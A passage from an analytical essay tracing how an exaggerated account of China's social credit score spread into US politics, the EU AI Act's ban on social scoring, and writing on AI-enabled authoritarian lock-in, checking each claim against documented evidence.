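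Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the social amplification of risk, in 1988. According to the summary in *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19*, the process begins with an event or a report of harm. People, groups and organisations act as "amplification stations" when they pick out some of its features, interpret them and pass on the result. Their reactions can cause effects well beyond the original harm, such as higher insurance costs or a loss of trust in institutions.

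*From Information Exposure to Protective Behaviors* distinguishes individuals, who interpret a risk through their own values, from organisations, which follow the rules of their institution and their role in it. A civil liberties group looks for warnings that bear on its own country's laws, and a company that sells privacy software has reason to stress threats to privacy, so both can change a story without lying.

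The theory may be too easy to apply to social credit. It allows for stations that play a risk down as well as stations that play it up, so almost any history would fit. Moussaïd and colleagues noted in 2015 that risk researchers widely assumed the framework was right but had done little to test it. Some have since tested individual links. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* reports an experiment on AI health advice in which coverage that stressed risks led people to see the technology as more dangerous. The effect was large, with the type of coverage accounting for about a fifth of the variation in perceived risk that the other factors left unexplained. This supports the link between coverage and perception, but the participants were judging a product they might use themselves, while few readers of the citizen-score story would ever live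 under such a score.

### What framing does to opinion

A story can also mislead by selection, with every fact in it correct. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested how much selection matters among people who live under the system. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three universities, in the east, north and west of the country. They assigned the students at random to four groups:

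- a control group, which received neither description;
- a group that read about the system's role in keeping order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident;
- a group that read about political repression, such as the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government;
- a group that read both.

Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Information about repression lowered it by 12 per cent, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, which would be about 0.9 of a point. Information about social order did not raise it. The students had probably heard that information already. Of the 646 state media items the researchers analysed, 2.8 per cent had a negative tone, and only one contained a sentence about possible repression. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media, which may be because the information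 about repression was newer to them.

Even after the fall to about 6.6, students were still fairly supportive. The true effect may be larger, because students who had just read that the system punishes critics had a reason not to criticise it in a survey. The sample was also narrow, since students at elite universities are better informed than most people. The researchers' nationwide survey of 2,028 internet users linked state media to higher support, but it is weaker evidence because it had no random assignment. People who already trusted the government may have followed its media more.

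Two newer experiments suggest which facts most affect people's reactions. Xu, Krueger and colleagues found that a Western framing of repressive surveillance lowered support when participants read that the system monitored social behaviour, but made no difference when they read that it monitored finances. In *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a survey experiment with 50 interviews, learning about digital control reduced positive emotions much more than it increased negative ones. It also reduced support for the government's digital policies, most of all when people saw themselves as the target.

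These results apply only indirectly to the popular account, because they measure support among Chinese respondents, not foreigners' beliefs about how the system works. But they help explain why claims about jaywalking and video games attract more attention than claims about court debtors, since nearly all readers have crossed on a red light and most don't expect to ignore a court judgment.

### Did the story spread because it was nearly true?

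Another possible explanation is that people abroad accepted the citizen score because it fitted what they already knew in 2015, that the Chinese state censors the internet and jails critics. If so, the copying of the story would have mattered little.

The same article can reasonably persuade a reader about one country and not about another. In an invented example, a reader who knows about Chinese censorship thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China has a national score, but only a 5 per cent chance that the Netherlands does. The reader then sees an article that is three times as likely to appear if the score exists as if it doesn't. By the ordinary rules of probability, the estimate should rise to 67 per cent for China but only 14 per cent for the Netherlands.

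The belief about repression was also partly true of social credit itself. At least ten local governments wrote penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes, according to the Stanford Center. Chinese students seem to share some of the worry. In a MERICS survey, they rated government surveillance as a greater risk than private companies abusing data. Official media had mostly discussed the companies, so the students must have got this concern elsewhere.

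But knowledge of Chinese repression doesn't explain the story's details well. If it had shaped the story, petitioning should be prominent, because local schemes most clearly punished people for making trouble when they petitioned. Instead, the popular lists of offences feature jaywalking, video games and having the wrong friends. The first readers on MetaFilter referred to *1984* and science fiction, not to reports on Chinese policing. Writers also couldn't have worked out Sesame Credit's points scale from a true belief about the government's character, so they had to copy it.

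A match with existing beliefs doesn't show that those beliefs came from knowledge. When MERICS asked Chinese and German students about the same measures, between 41 and 57 per cent of the Chinese students approved, depending on the measure, but never more than 19 per cent of the German students. The gap could come from German press coverage, different values or a sounder fear of state power among the Germans, and the approval rates alone can't settle which. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) make a related objection to Sunstein's account of public fear. They argue that people's views of danger reflect their cultural commitments, so mistakes in reasoning and social pressure can't fully explain those views.

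People's prior beliefs probably helped determine which story they accepted, and copying probably supplied its contents. How much each contributed is an open question that several kinds of evidence could help settle.

| Evidence | If copying mattered most | If prior belief mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in different articles | The same odd mistakes recur | The mistakes vary but all point towards repression |
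| Readers who know a lot about Chinese censorship | They believe in the score only if they have met the story often | They believe in it after meeting it once |
| Changes in belief over time | Belief rises after widely read articles | Belief rises after news of real repression |
| The same report, set in China or in a democracy | Caveats disappear equally fast in both | Caveats disappear faster in the Chinese version |

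The only evidence available now is on mistakes, and it points to copying, at least for the early articles. But the sample is biased, because copied mistakes are much easier to spot than independent ones.

The comparison between countries would be the cleanest test, and it would be cheap. Researchers could write a short, accurate description of a city points scheme, with its caveats, and give it to several hundred people outside China. They would tell half the readers that the city was in China and half that it was in a democracy. Each person would rewrite the description from memory for the next, through five or six retellings. Counting the lost caveats and invented penalties in each version would show how much the word "China" adds to the distortion that retelling normally causes.

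## How the account entered law and policy

The popular account entered the record of the United States Congress on 11 July 2018, at a hearing on Chinese trade held by two subcommittees of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. New American tariffs on China had taken effect five days earlier. According to the committee's transcript, *China's Predatory Trade and Investment Strategy* (2018), the California Democrat Brad Sherman asked to add to the record a Foreign Policy article that contradicted the account. He then told his colleagues that China was going to give every citizen a "social score", and that people with bad scores would lose access to passports and loans. To get a good score, he said, "You have to buy Chinese products."

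The article was Mistreanu's magazine report from Rongcheng, *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* (2018). Mistreanu wrote nothing about buying Chinese products, and she mentioned a passport only once, as the document a blacklisted journalist could still use to buy plane tickets. She did report that Rongcheng's high scorers got better terms on loans, but she also wrote that the national system would not give people a single three-digit score. She cited Creemers's view that such a "caricature" could not work technically or politically.

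Sherman could have found stronger material in the same article. The journalist with the passport was Liu Hu, an investigative reporter who lost a defamation case over something he published in 2013. He sent the money he owed to the wrong account, and the court put him on its list of defaulters. He paid again and sent the judge a picture of the transfer, but his name stayed on the list. The case shows how a reporter can lose a lawsuit and then be unable to get off a travel blacklist, though it involves no score or AI and doesn't prove that anyone meant to punish him for his reporting. Sherman was arguing about the trade deficit, and a score that rewarded people for buying Chinese goods suited that argument better. The members who made opening statements after him did not return to the subject.

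Three months later, on 4 October, Mike Pence described the system in a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Pence (2018), in *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, called it the "so-called 'Social Credit Score'" and quoted its "official blueprint", which would "allow the trustworthy to roam everywhere under heaven". Mistreanu had quoted the same line of the Outline in almost identical English. The translation on Creemers's blog uses different wording, so Pence's speechwriters probably took the line from press coverage, though not necessarily from her article.

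Pence gave the score two sentences in a long speech about trade, military power and Chinese influence in American politics. Before and after them, he listed internet censorship, the persecution of Christians and the detention of as many as one million Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The evidence for these is separate from the evidence about social credit and much stronger, but a listener who later learned that the national score didn't exist might have doubted them too.

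Neither the hearing nor the speech made law. But by January 2020 the executive branch and some members of Congress had called the system a major concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (2020). They said it was likely to give the Chinese government control over American citizens and companies in China.

### What Congress's own advisers commissioned

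In November 2020 Congress received a much more accurate description of the system. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had asked the consultancy Trivium to study how the system treats companies. The report, *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Schaefer 2020), drew on several thousand Chinese sources, including technical manuals, data catalogues and procurement documents.

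Schaefer found that at least 44 state agencies were adding records to files on companies, and that most registered companies already had one. She rejected the common belief that the system's main purpose was to score companies. She found no sign that the files included facial recognition video, social media data or shopping histories. Some regulators were testing sensors that could detect violations remotely, such as a factory exceeding its emissions quota. But she knew of no case in which a machine had both collected the data and imposed a penalty without a human regulator.

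She also identified risks that the popular account leaves out. The system strengthens the enforcement of every Chinese law, including laws on online censorship and on how companies refer to Taiwan. A biased official can do more damage than before, because one unfair fine goes into a file that other agencies use. A company's file is linked to those of its senior staff, so officials could pressure a foreign firm by targeting its managers. If agencies came to rely on algorithms for recommendations, it would be hard to check that these were fair.

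Her findings on technology match those of MERICS a few months later, although the two used different collections of documents. *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, covers companies, so it is weaker evidence about how cities treat residents. It found no evidence that regulators were applying the system unfairly to foreign firms. The commission's own page about the report was gloomier and described a considerable risk to foreign firms' market access, especially because Chinese companies and trade associations could help collect data and enforce blacklists.

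### How China figured in Europe's ban

The European Union's concern about social scoring led it to ban the practice in its AI Act, a regulation that sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits a few of them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

Europeans did mention China when they discussed social scoring. Brussee quotes statements from parliamentary debates and online commentary in Europe, one of which predicted "the disappearance of all freedoms" and added, "In China, they call it social credit." Some scholars also explain the ban by referring to China. *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025), a literature review, describes the forbidden systems as "analogous to China's Social Credit System". These examples show how people talked about social scoring and later interpreted the ban, but not why the Commission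 wrote it.

The wording of the 2021 draft EU AI Act suggests a possible link to the popular account of the Chinese system. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021), the draft banned "trustworthiness" scores used by public authorities or on their behalf. "Trustworthiness" is also the usual English word for what the Chinese system is meant to promote, and the popular account centers on a state that rates how trustworthy its citizens are. But the Act's official reasons do not mention China. Recital 31, which explains the ban in the preamble, refers to discrimination, exclusion and unfair treatment. The similar wording is not direct evidence of influence, as a working paper or drafter's statement citing the Chinese system would be.

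According to *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), legislators then dropped the word "trustworthiness" from the clause and extended the ban to private companies, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and colleagues had recommended.

### What Article 5(1)(c) forbids

The final clause has three conditions, and a practice is banned only if it meets all of them.

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system. The Act defines this as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or other outputs. The preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.
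2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time. It does so from their social behaviour, or from personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment of at least one of two kinds: treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

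The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its interpretation, *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. Under the guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A one-off rating based on a single situation generally falls outside the ban. People can be treated worse without provable damage, for example if a score singles them out for extra inspections.

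The guidelines also answer an objection from Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who expected that nobody would be clearly liable because sellers would blame their customers and authorities would claim that the score had never fully decided anything. Under the guidelines, the score need not be the only cause of the treatment, as long as it plays a sufficiently important role. An authority is also covered if it uses a score that another organisation produced.

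The guidelines do less to settle what counts as the same "context". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that credit card records and welfare payments could belong to one context, because both involve money, or to two. The Commission leaves the question to case-by-case assessment. Its guidelines also aren't binding. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

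### Applying the ban

The Act does not govern how Chinese authorities treat people in China, but one can ask how it would apply if a public body or bank in the EU ran similar schemes.

| | City score like Meritown's | Court debtor list | Welfare fraud model | Bank credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an AI system | No | No | Yes, if it infers risk from data | Often |
| Rates people over time | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
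| Leads to unrelated or disproportionate treatment | Yes | Arguable | Yes, if it uses irrelevant data | No, if it uses only financial data |
| Banned | No | No | Yes, if it uses irrelevant data | No, if it uses only financial data |

The ban would not apply to a score like Meritown's, although the city comes closer to the popular account than almost anywhere else that researchers have studied. The guidelines describe a very similar case, in which a hypothetical municipality blacklists residents for volunteering too little, returning library books late or leaving rubbish out on the wrong day, but that municipality uses AI, while Meritown uses a fixed catalogue of points. The ban probably still wouldn't apply if the city put the catalogue into a computer program, because the program would only apply rules that people wrote. It would apply if the city trained a model to predict which residents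 were untrustworthy. Most of the Chinese system would also fall outside the ban, because MERICS found that it relied mainly on human decisions.

A European city that switched from penalties to rewards, as Rongcheng did in 2021, could still fall under the ban. The guidelines say it may also cover preferential treatment, because favouring some people means treating others less well.

A court debtor list would also fail the first condition, since a judge decides who goes on it. It may not meet the second, because a listing usually rests on one unpaid judgment. On the third, a court could argue that a ban on flights and expensive hotels is closely related to an unpaid debt, because it stops people spending money they owe. That argument works less well for the ban on civil service jobs.

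European blacklists have faced legal problems under laws other than the AI Act. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, describes a register of fraud suspicions at the Dutch tax authority that combined information from the authority's own files, other public bodies and third parties. The Dutch data protection regulator found the register unlawful under data protection law because it had no legal basis and no well-defined purpose. A European Meritown would probably face its first challenge under data protection law too.

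The ban matters most for welfare scoring. Under the guidelines, an agency may not use AI to predict benefit fraud from data such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media, but it may use relevant data that it has collected lawfully. Another of the Commission's examples closely follows a scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly pursued families for childcare benefit fraud. In the example, officials use low income and dual nationality to sort parents into risk categories, then stop their benefits and demand repayment, which drives many families into severe hardship.

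Ordinary credit scoring remains legal if it uses relevant financial data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that scoring by SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans, could count as an automated decision under data protection law if lenders relied heavily on the result. That gives customers certain rights but does not make the score illegal. A lender that used unrelated personal characteristics to decide on a housing loan would break the AI Act.

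Sesame Credit's loyalty perks would probably be legal in the EU, where online shops may offer faster refunds to customers with a good purchase history. But Mistreanu reported that its scores drew on users' friends on the payment app Alipay, and EU consumer credit law forbids lenders to use information from social networks. Company ratings, which make up much of the official Chinese system, are mostly outside the EU ban on social scoring because it protects people, not companies. The ban could apply if a company's score were based on its employees' behaviour and directly affected them.

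### UNESCO and the American states

In November 2021 UNESCO's 193 member states, including China, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* by consensus. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Brussee notes that China's pledge would have baffled anyone who believed the popular account. But the central authorities had already turned against punitive scores, and few local schemes used AI, so the pledge on scoring required little change from them. The pledge on mass surveillance was much harder to reconcile with the country's police camera programmes. The recommendation is not legally binding, and the sentence defines neither term.

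The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, forbids government bodies to use AI to give people a social score that leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to their behaviour. The wording is so close to the EU clause that the drafters must have borrowed from it, directly or through another bill. They added a third kind of harm, the violation of constitutional or other legal rights, but left out private companies, so a Texan landlord or insurer could use a score that the EU would ban. The documented influence on the Texas law is European, and any Chinese influence was indirect.

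Florida's House Bill 3 of 2023 owes more to the popular account. It restricts banks' use of a "social credit score" based on such things as customers' political opinions, religious beliefs or gun ownership. Americans became familiar with that phrase through reports about China. The law applies whether or not a bank uses AI.

By then, many American conservatives were using the Chinese system to illustrate what their opponents might do to them. In The Week's *The plausible dystopia of a social credit system*, the columnist Damon Linker called some of this paranoid but thought the core worry was sound. His main recent example was Canada's response to the 2022 truck drivers' protests, when emergency powers allowed banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Linker described China's system as rewarding conformity and punishing dissent, but his argument about Canada did not depend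 on this description.

### Does the wrong example matter?

A ban can be justified even if its best-known example is wrong. Many countries outlawed human cloning before anybody had cloned a person. The justification depends on whether the practice would be harmful and whether somebody might plausibly try it. Even without a national score, some local governments in China had already penalised people through scores, and others hoped to add machine learning. European welfare offices had also shown how much damage risk profiles can do.

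The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the ban in June 2021 because social scoring could lead to discrimination and went against European values. Smuha and colleagues wanted the ban to cover more, which suggests they supported it.

Brussee argues that using social credit as a metaphor for dangerous technology makes people lose sight of "potentially acute technological threats much closer to reality" and draws attention away from the surveillance that people in China actually face. Daum makes a similar objection.

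If they are right, a law written with China in mind will probably cover a state that rates everybody but miss more ordinary kinds of scoring. The 2021 draft had this weakness. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, whose criticism did not depend on any view about China, could not tell whether the draft covered welfare scoring, and saw no good reason to exempt companies that control delivery, telecommunications or transport. They concluded that legislators still had work to do to make the clause "clearly applicable to anything".

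The final version is less open to this objection. The guidelines give ten main examples of banned scoring. Eight involve activities European institutions already carry out, such as tax inspections, unemployment support, student grants and insurance, and three of the eight have footnotes citing real programmes in countries including the Netherlands and Poland. Only the other two, which cite no real cases, resemble the popular account. One is the municipality that blacklists residents, and the other is a government that rates citizens on their friends, purchases and online activity and makes it harder for low scorers to travel.

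The objection still has force for the police. The guidelines place police scoring outside the ban, even if it combines data from many parts of a person's life, as long as the data are relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is proportionate. A separate clause forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime, but only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. Yet MERICS judged China's police systems more invasive than social credit, so anyone who supported the ban because of China would have had more reason to worry about the police than about city points schemes.

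How much the ban protects people will also depend on enforcement. National authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's 2026 analysis found that none had announced any action over social scoring. The clause had not changed. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether public authorities can be fined, so a welfare office could break the ban without being fined.

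## How the account entered writing on AI risk

Arguments about AI risk depend more on the facts about China than a ban on social scoring does. Anyone who predicts that AI could make a dictatorship permanent needs evidence that AI can control a population, and some writers have cited China's social credit system.

How much the mistake matters depends on how writers use the example. Some mention social credit in passing, as an illustration they could swap for another. Others present it as proof that AI-enabled control already works. It can also be a premise of a forecast. A reader can tell which by deleting the mention and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

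Seven texts show the range, though they are too few to show how common the popular account is in this field. The oldest is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018). *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* and *Global AI Ethics* followed in July 2019, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in 2023. These four are now historical texts, written when AI could do far less, and three of them predate MERICS's 2021 correction.

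The other three are from 2026. *AI Authoritarian Tools*, last edited in January, is a page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares AI systems in six countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines possible routes to catastrophe.

| Text | What it contains on social credit | Role | Conclusion without it |
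|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2018, history) | China is exploring a score | Illustration | Unchanged |
| *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019, history) | Low scores bring travel bans | Proof | Loses one case |
| *Global AI Ethics* (2019, history) | No national AI-driven score exists | Correction | Not applicable |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023, history) | Nothing in its argument about concentrated power | None | Unchanged |
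| Longterm Wiki (2026) | 1.16 billion people have scores | Proof and premise | Weaker |
| Sania and colleagues (2026) | AI scores people's behaviour | Illustration | Unchanged |
| *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) | Nothing in its passage on concentrated power | None | Unchanged |

### Illustrations that could be swapped

Brundage, Avin and colleagues mentioned social credit in a chapter on political security, writing that the Chinese government was "exploring ways to leverage online and offline data" to produce a score for its citizens. Their footnote cites Rachel Botsman's October 2017 feature in Wired's British edition, one of the magazine stories that spread the popular account. Most retellings dropped the hedge "exploring", which was about right in early 2018, when city pilots were under way.

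Brundage and colleagues used social credit as an example in a contrast between political systems. They argued that in democracies, technology's effects on politics emerge from the actions of many companies and officials, while the Chinese state shapes political discussion on purpose. Censorship, which they named in the same sentence as social credit, is enough to support this contrast.

Their argument about surveillance doesn't rely on the score either. They wrote that many authoritarian governments could already collect data on most citizens, but that using the data cost too much. AI could lower the cost by identifying whom to watch, for instance through network analysis that picks out the leaders of an opposition group, and by finding the few minutes of video that a human agent needs to see.

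The real social credit system would have been a better example for this argument than the imagined one. The cities that MERICS examined had far more data than they could use, some of it in spreadsheets uploaded as images. Current AI models can read such files easily, which removes one obstacle for an official who wants to exploit the records. This worry is narrower than the fear of a national score, but the evidence for it is better.

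Eight years later, Sania and colleagues repeated the popular account without qualification. In their review of earlier research, they gave the social credit system as an example of mass surveillance by AI that gathers and sorts large amounts of data for "behavioral scoring". Their source is an August 2018 journal article by Liang and colleagues, published before the central authorities ruled out penalties for low scores and before researchers had done most of the fieldwork.

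Yet social credit is not among the six systems studied in the paper. The paper includes only systems with credible evidence of machine learning or other advanced statistics, and its Chinese case is the police platform in Xinjiang. Social credit would probably not have qualified, so the paper's findings don't depend on the sentence in the review.

Sania and colleagues had expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and dictatorships, but they found the same ones in both, in different combinations. For example, governments reused administrative data to punish opponents, and staff ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge. Fragmented systems, like centralised ones, could do harm, because they spread responsibility among so many people that it was hard to hold anyone to account. These findings fit the documented social credit system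 rather well, since its blacklists are fragmented, with one agency compiling a list and a dozen others enforcing it.

### Two papers from July 2019

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* sorts cases of AI going wrong into categories. One is a Chinese scoring system "reminiscent of a Black Mirror episode", a reference to the television drama about technology. According to the paper, the system draws on social media and Sesame Credit, buying video games can lower a score, and people with poor scores cannot use certain flights and hotels. The video game claim had been circulating for nearly four years when the paper appeared.

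Here the paper uses social credit as proof, since it goes on to call the dangers in the West "more nascent", implying that they have already arrived in China. Without this example, it would still have the case of AI blocking mentions of the Tiananmen massacre on Chinese social media. But an unfounded case does more damage in a catalogue of failures than in an essay, because other researchers may count the entries or look for patterns in them.

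The review *Global AI Ethics*, which appeared in the same month, rejected the claims about a national score, cameras and AI. It also argued for caution about Chinese claims in general, because governments exaggerate their surveillance when they want to look powerful and play it down when they want to look harmless. American officials, for example, overstated how well the National Security Agency's programmes had prevented terrorist attacks.

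*Global AI Ethics* uses the widely told story of a man in China whom facial recognition picked out of a crowd of 60,000 at a pop concert. The story suggests that cameras can find anyone anywhere, but the smart glasses that some Chinese police wore at the time needed a person to stand still for several seconds, and officers mostly used them to check identities. Facial recognition has improved since, so the detail about the glasses is out of date. The point about motives still holds, because if people believe that the state sees everything, many will behave as though it does, whatever the cameras can do.

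An official boast is therefore good evidence of what a government wants people to believe, but not of what it can do. Foreign writers who repeat such boasts as warnings may help the government that made them, though perhaps not much, because few of their readers live in China.

### What the 1.16 billion figure counts

Longterm Wiki's page on authoritarian tools is worth studying, though nobody has shown that the wiki is influential. The page's source text is public and an earlier version survives, so readers can see how its claims changed.

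The page's overview describes a Chinese surveillance state made up of more than 350 million cameras, "a social credit database covering 1.16 billion individuals" and platforms for analysing behaviour. The 1.16 billion figure links to an article in the state newspaper Global Times, *China builds world's largest and most comprehensive social credit system* (2025).

That article reports on a press conference held on 2 April 2025 by Ren Yongmei, an official at the People's Bank of China. Ren announced that by the end of 2024 the country's credit reporting system had collected data on 1.16 billion individuals and 140 million enterprises and other organisations. She described credit reports from the "financial credit database" as a kind of economic identity card. People who pay on time and keep to their contracts get loans more easily. The article's last paragraph covers the 23-point policy document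 on social credit, which the authorities had published that Monday. A hurried reader could easily confuse the database with the policy.

The central bank's earlier figures confirm which database Ren meant. In April 2019 the People's Bank of China's *PBC Official Answers Press Questions on Credit Reporting System* put the number of people in its Credit Reference Center's database at 990 million. Two months later a deputy governor, Zhu Hexin, repeated the figure, and Xinhua's *China boasts world's largest social credit system* (2019) reported it. The government portal gov.cn gave a total for the end of 2019.

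| Date | People on file | Reported by | Name for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | 990 million | People's Bank of China | Credit reporting system |
| June 2019 | 990 million | Xinhua | "Social credit system" in the headline |
| End of 2019 | Over 1 billion | gov.cn | Credit record system |
| End of 2024 | 1.16 billion | Global Times | "Social credit system" in the headline |

The number of people grew by a little under 3 per cent a year, as expected of a single database. The number of businesses rose from 28 million at the end of 2019 to 140 million at the end of 2024, probably because the bank began to count more kinds of business.

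In 2019 the files covered loans, repayments over the past five years, and telephone bills more than two months overdue, but not yet water or electricity bills. People could see their own report for free twice a year, and bad entries disappeared after five years. The bank handled 41,000 individual disputes in 2018 and reported settling 99.2 per cent of them.

A file didn't always contain a credit history, let alone a rating. In 2019 the bank counted 460 million people without credit records. Only about 410 million of China's roughly 1.4 billion people could have been outside the database, so at least 50 million people, and possibly as many as 460 million, had a file with no credit record in it.

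The Global Times headline is not strictly false, since "social credit system" is an umbrella term and the central bank described its database in 2019 as part of building that system. *A Billion People Are Now Part of China's Credit Reporting System* (Kirton, 2019) covered Zhu's briefing for the business magazine Caixin under an accurate headline. The article's web address still contains the words "controversial social credit system", so someone at the magazine apparently saw the problem with the phrase and changed the headline.

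Longterm Wiki did not make that change, and one of its pages uses the 1.16 billion figure with three different meanings. The overview describes a database that "covers" 1.16 billion people. The page's diagram is labelled "1.16B individuals scored". The short description at the top refers to 350 million cameras "monitoring 1.16 billion individuals", which uses the number of people with financial records as the number watched by cameras. A summary of the page, labelled in its data as the work of a language model, repeats the figure.

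Financial files on 1.16 billion people could still be used for political ends, especially since they also record court defaults and official penalties. But the number of files is not evidence that anybody uses them to judge behaviour.

### An improvement without a study

An earlier version of *AI Authoritarian Tools* claimed that pilots of Sesame Credit had produced a "20-30% improvement in targeted behaviors" and presented this as a sign of great potential for social control.

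The claim cannot be traced further, because the sentence names no study, behaviour, place or date, and its only link is on the words "Sesame Credit". The improvement could mean that customers repaid loans more often than similar customers without a score, or that they returned more rented bicycles on time. Those results would need different data and have different implications, and readers cannot tell whether the claim refers to either.

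Even a well-sourced figure would describe how customers respond to a company's perks, and would be weak evidence of how citizens respond to the state. MERICS found in 2021 that the authorities were still keeping private technology firms out of developing the official system. It also judged social credit the least digitised of China's technology-driven monitoring schemes, so it is an odd choice for the leading example of AI-enabled control.

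The wiki's editors have since improved the passage. The January 2026 version drops the remark about social control and adds a sentence suggesting that the system now focuses on companies rather than on scores for individuals, but it keeps the figure of 20 to 30 per cent. Elsewhere, the wiki summarises MERICS's correction of the popular account.

The editors have corrected other numbers too. The earlier version put the number of Uyghurs under surveillance at more than 200 million, and the later one at 12 million. The mistake may have come from the number of Chinese cameras, which the earlier version also gave as 200 million.

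The remaining problem is in the page's diagram, and it is harder to fix by changing a number. Arrows run from predictive policing to social credit scores, from scores to blacklists, and from blacklists to the suppression of dissent and a stable regime. In the documented system, blacklisting usually follows an unpaid court judgment, not a score or a police prediction.

The diagram labels the blacklists "33M+ travel bans". This figure is probably the sum of the air and high-speed rail tickets that the NDRC reported as refused by June 2019 (32.78 million), so the label appears to count refused tickets as bans.

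Social credit is a premise in this diagram because it links the police's predictions to the punishment of dissenters. Without it, the diagram would still connect prediction to stability through censorship and propaganda, so the page's conclusion could still hold with one fewer mechanism.

### The argument for lasting totalitarianism

The fear behind that diagram is older than social credit. The economist Bryan Caplan published a chapter on the danger of lasting totalitarianism in 2008, six years before the State Council's Outline. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* makes an AI-centered version of the case without mentioning China. The argument runs roughly as follows, with a last step that the book-length warnings usually leave implicit.

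1. Governments that fear terrorists with AI expand surveillance and keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands.
2. AI can collect, process and act on enormous amounts of information. A small group can therefore control a population without millions of willing officials.
3. The same group uses persuasive AI to shape opinion and autonomous weapons to apply force.
4. The regime survives moments at which dictatorships have often fallen, such as the death of the dictator, because AI systems provide continuity.
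5. Nobody inside or outside the country can correct it, so it lasts indefinitely.

*Political Power Lock-in*, a research report from the wiki's project, makes the strongest version of the last step's claim, that AI closes every traditional route to overthrowing a government at the same time.

The social credit system is relevant mainly to the second step. If an AI-driven score controlled 1.4 billion people, it would show that a state can replace its informers and clerks with software. The documented system does not show this, because it still relied on neighbourhood committees and villagers with notebooks.

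AI could do more of that work now than it could during the researchers' fieldwork, so the labour may soon be unnecessary. But better AI would not have made City Z's police willing to share their data, or its officials willing to risk protests by grading residents. Evidence for the second step has to come from elsewhere, mainly from police systems such as the one in Xinjiang.

The wiki also claims that comprehensive surveillance could detect more than 90 per cent of organised opposition before it became dangerous. It attributes this figure to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, but the January 2026 version links only to RAND's home page. Even if the figure were right, up to a tenth of organised opposition would escape early detection. The earlier version offered the absence of large protests in China as evidence that the surveillance worked. That is hard to reconcile with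 the protests against Covid controls in several Chinese cities in November 2022.

The other steps in the argument don't depend on social credit. How governments will react to AI-enabled terrorism is not yet known, and no dictatorship has yet tried to outlive its leader by relying on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses "could" and "may" for these steps, which suits a claim about what is possible but doesn't show how likely the outcome is. Readers who accept the logic but know that no national score exists therefore have less reason for confidence than readers who believe they have seen the system working.

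*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. According to the paper, this last step needs the most support, and anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper adds that the harm could come from AI that works exactly as its operators intend.

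The real social credit system does offer evidence on that question. Even in an authoritarian state, newspaper criticism, a public backlash and orders from the centre led local officials to soften or drop their scoring schemes. But the central leadership could give up these schemes without losing much. A newspaper would probably find it much harder to attack police surveillance, which the leadership wants.

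## What is documented about AI and political control in China

The strongest evidence that Chinese authorities use computers for political control comes from Xinjiang, a north-western region where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. From late 2016 the authorities there sent people to "political education" camps, which by 2019 held up to a million people, according to credible estimates. A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped choose whom to send by combining data on residents and giving officials the names of people it flagged as suspicious. The police ran it, not the agencies responsible for social credit.

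### Inside a police app

Officials used a phone app to send information to the platform and receive orders from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) presents the results. The researchers had no login and never connected to the platform's servers. They rebuilt as many of the app's screens as they could and read the source code for the rest. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots. The report is therefore strong evidence of what officials had to record and check, but weaker evidence of what the central computers did with the information.

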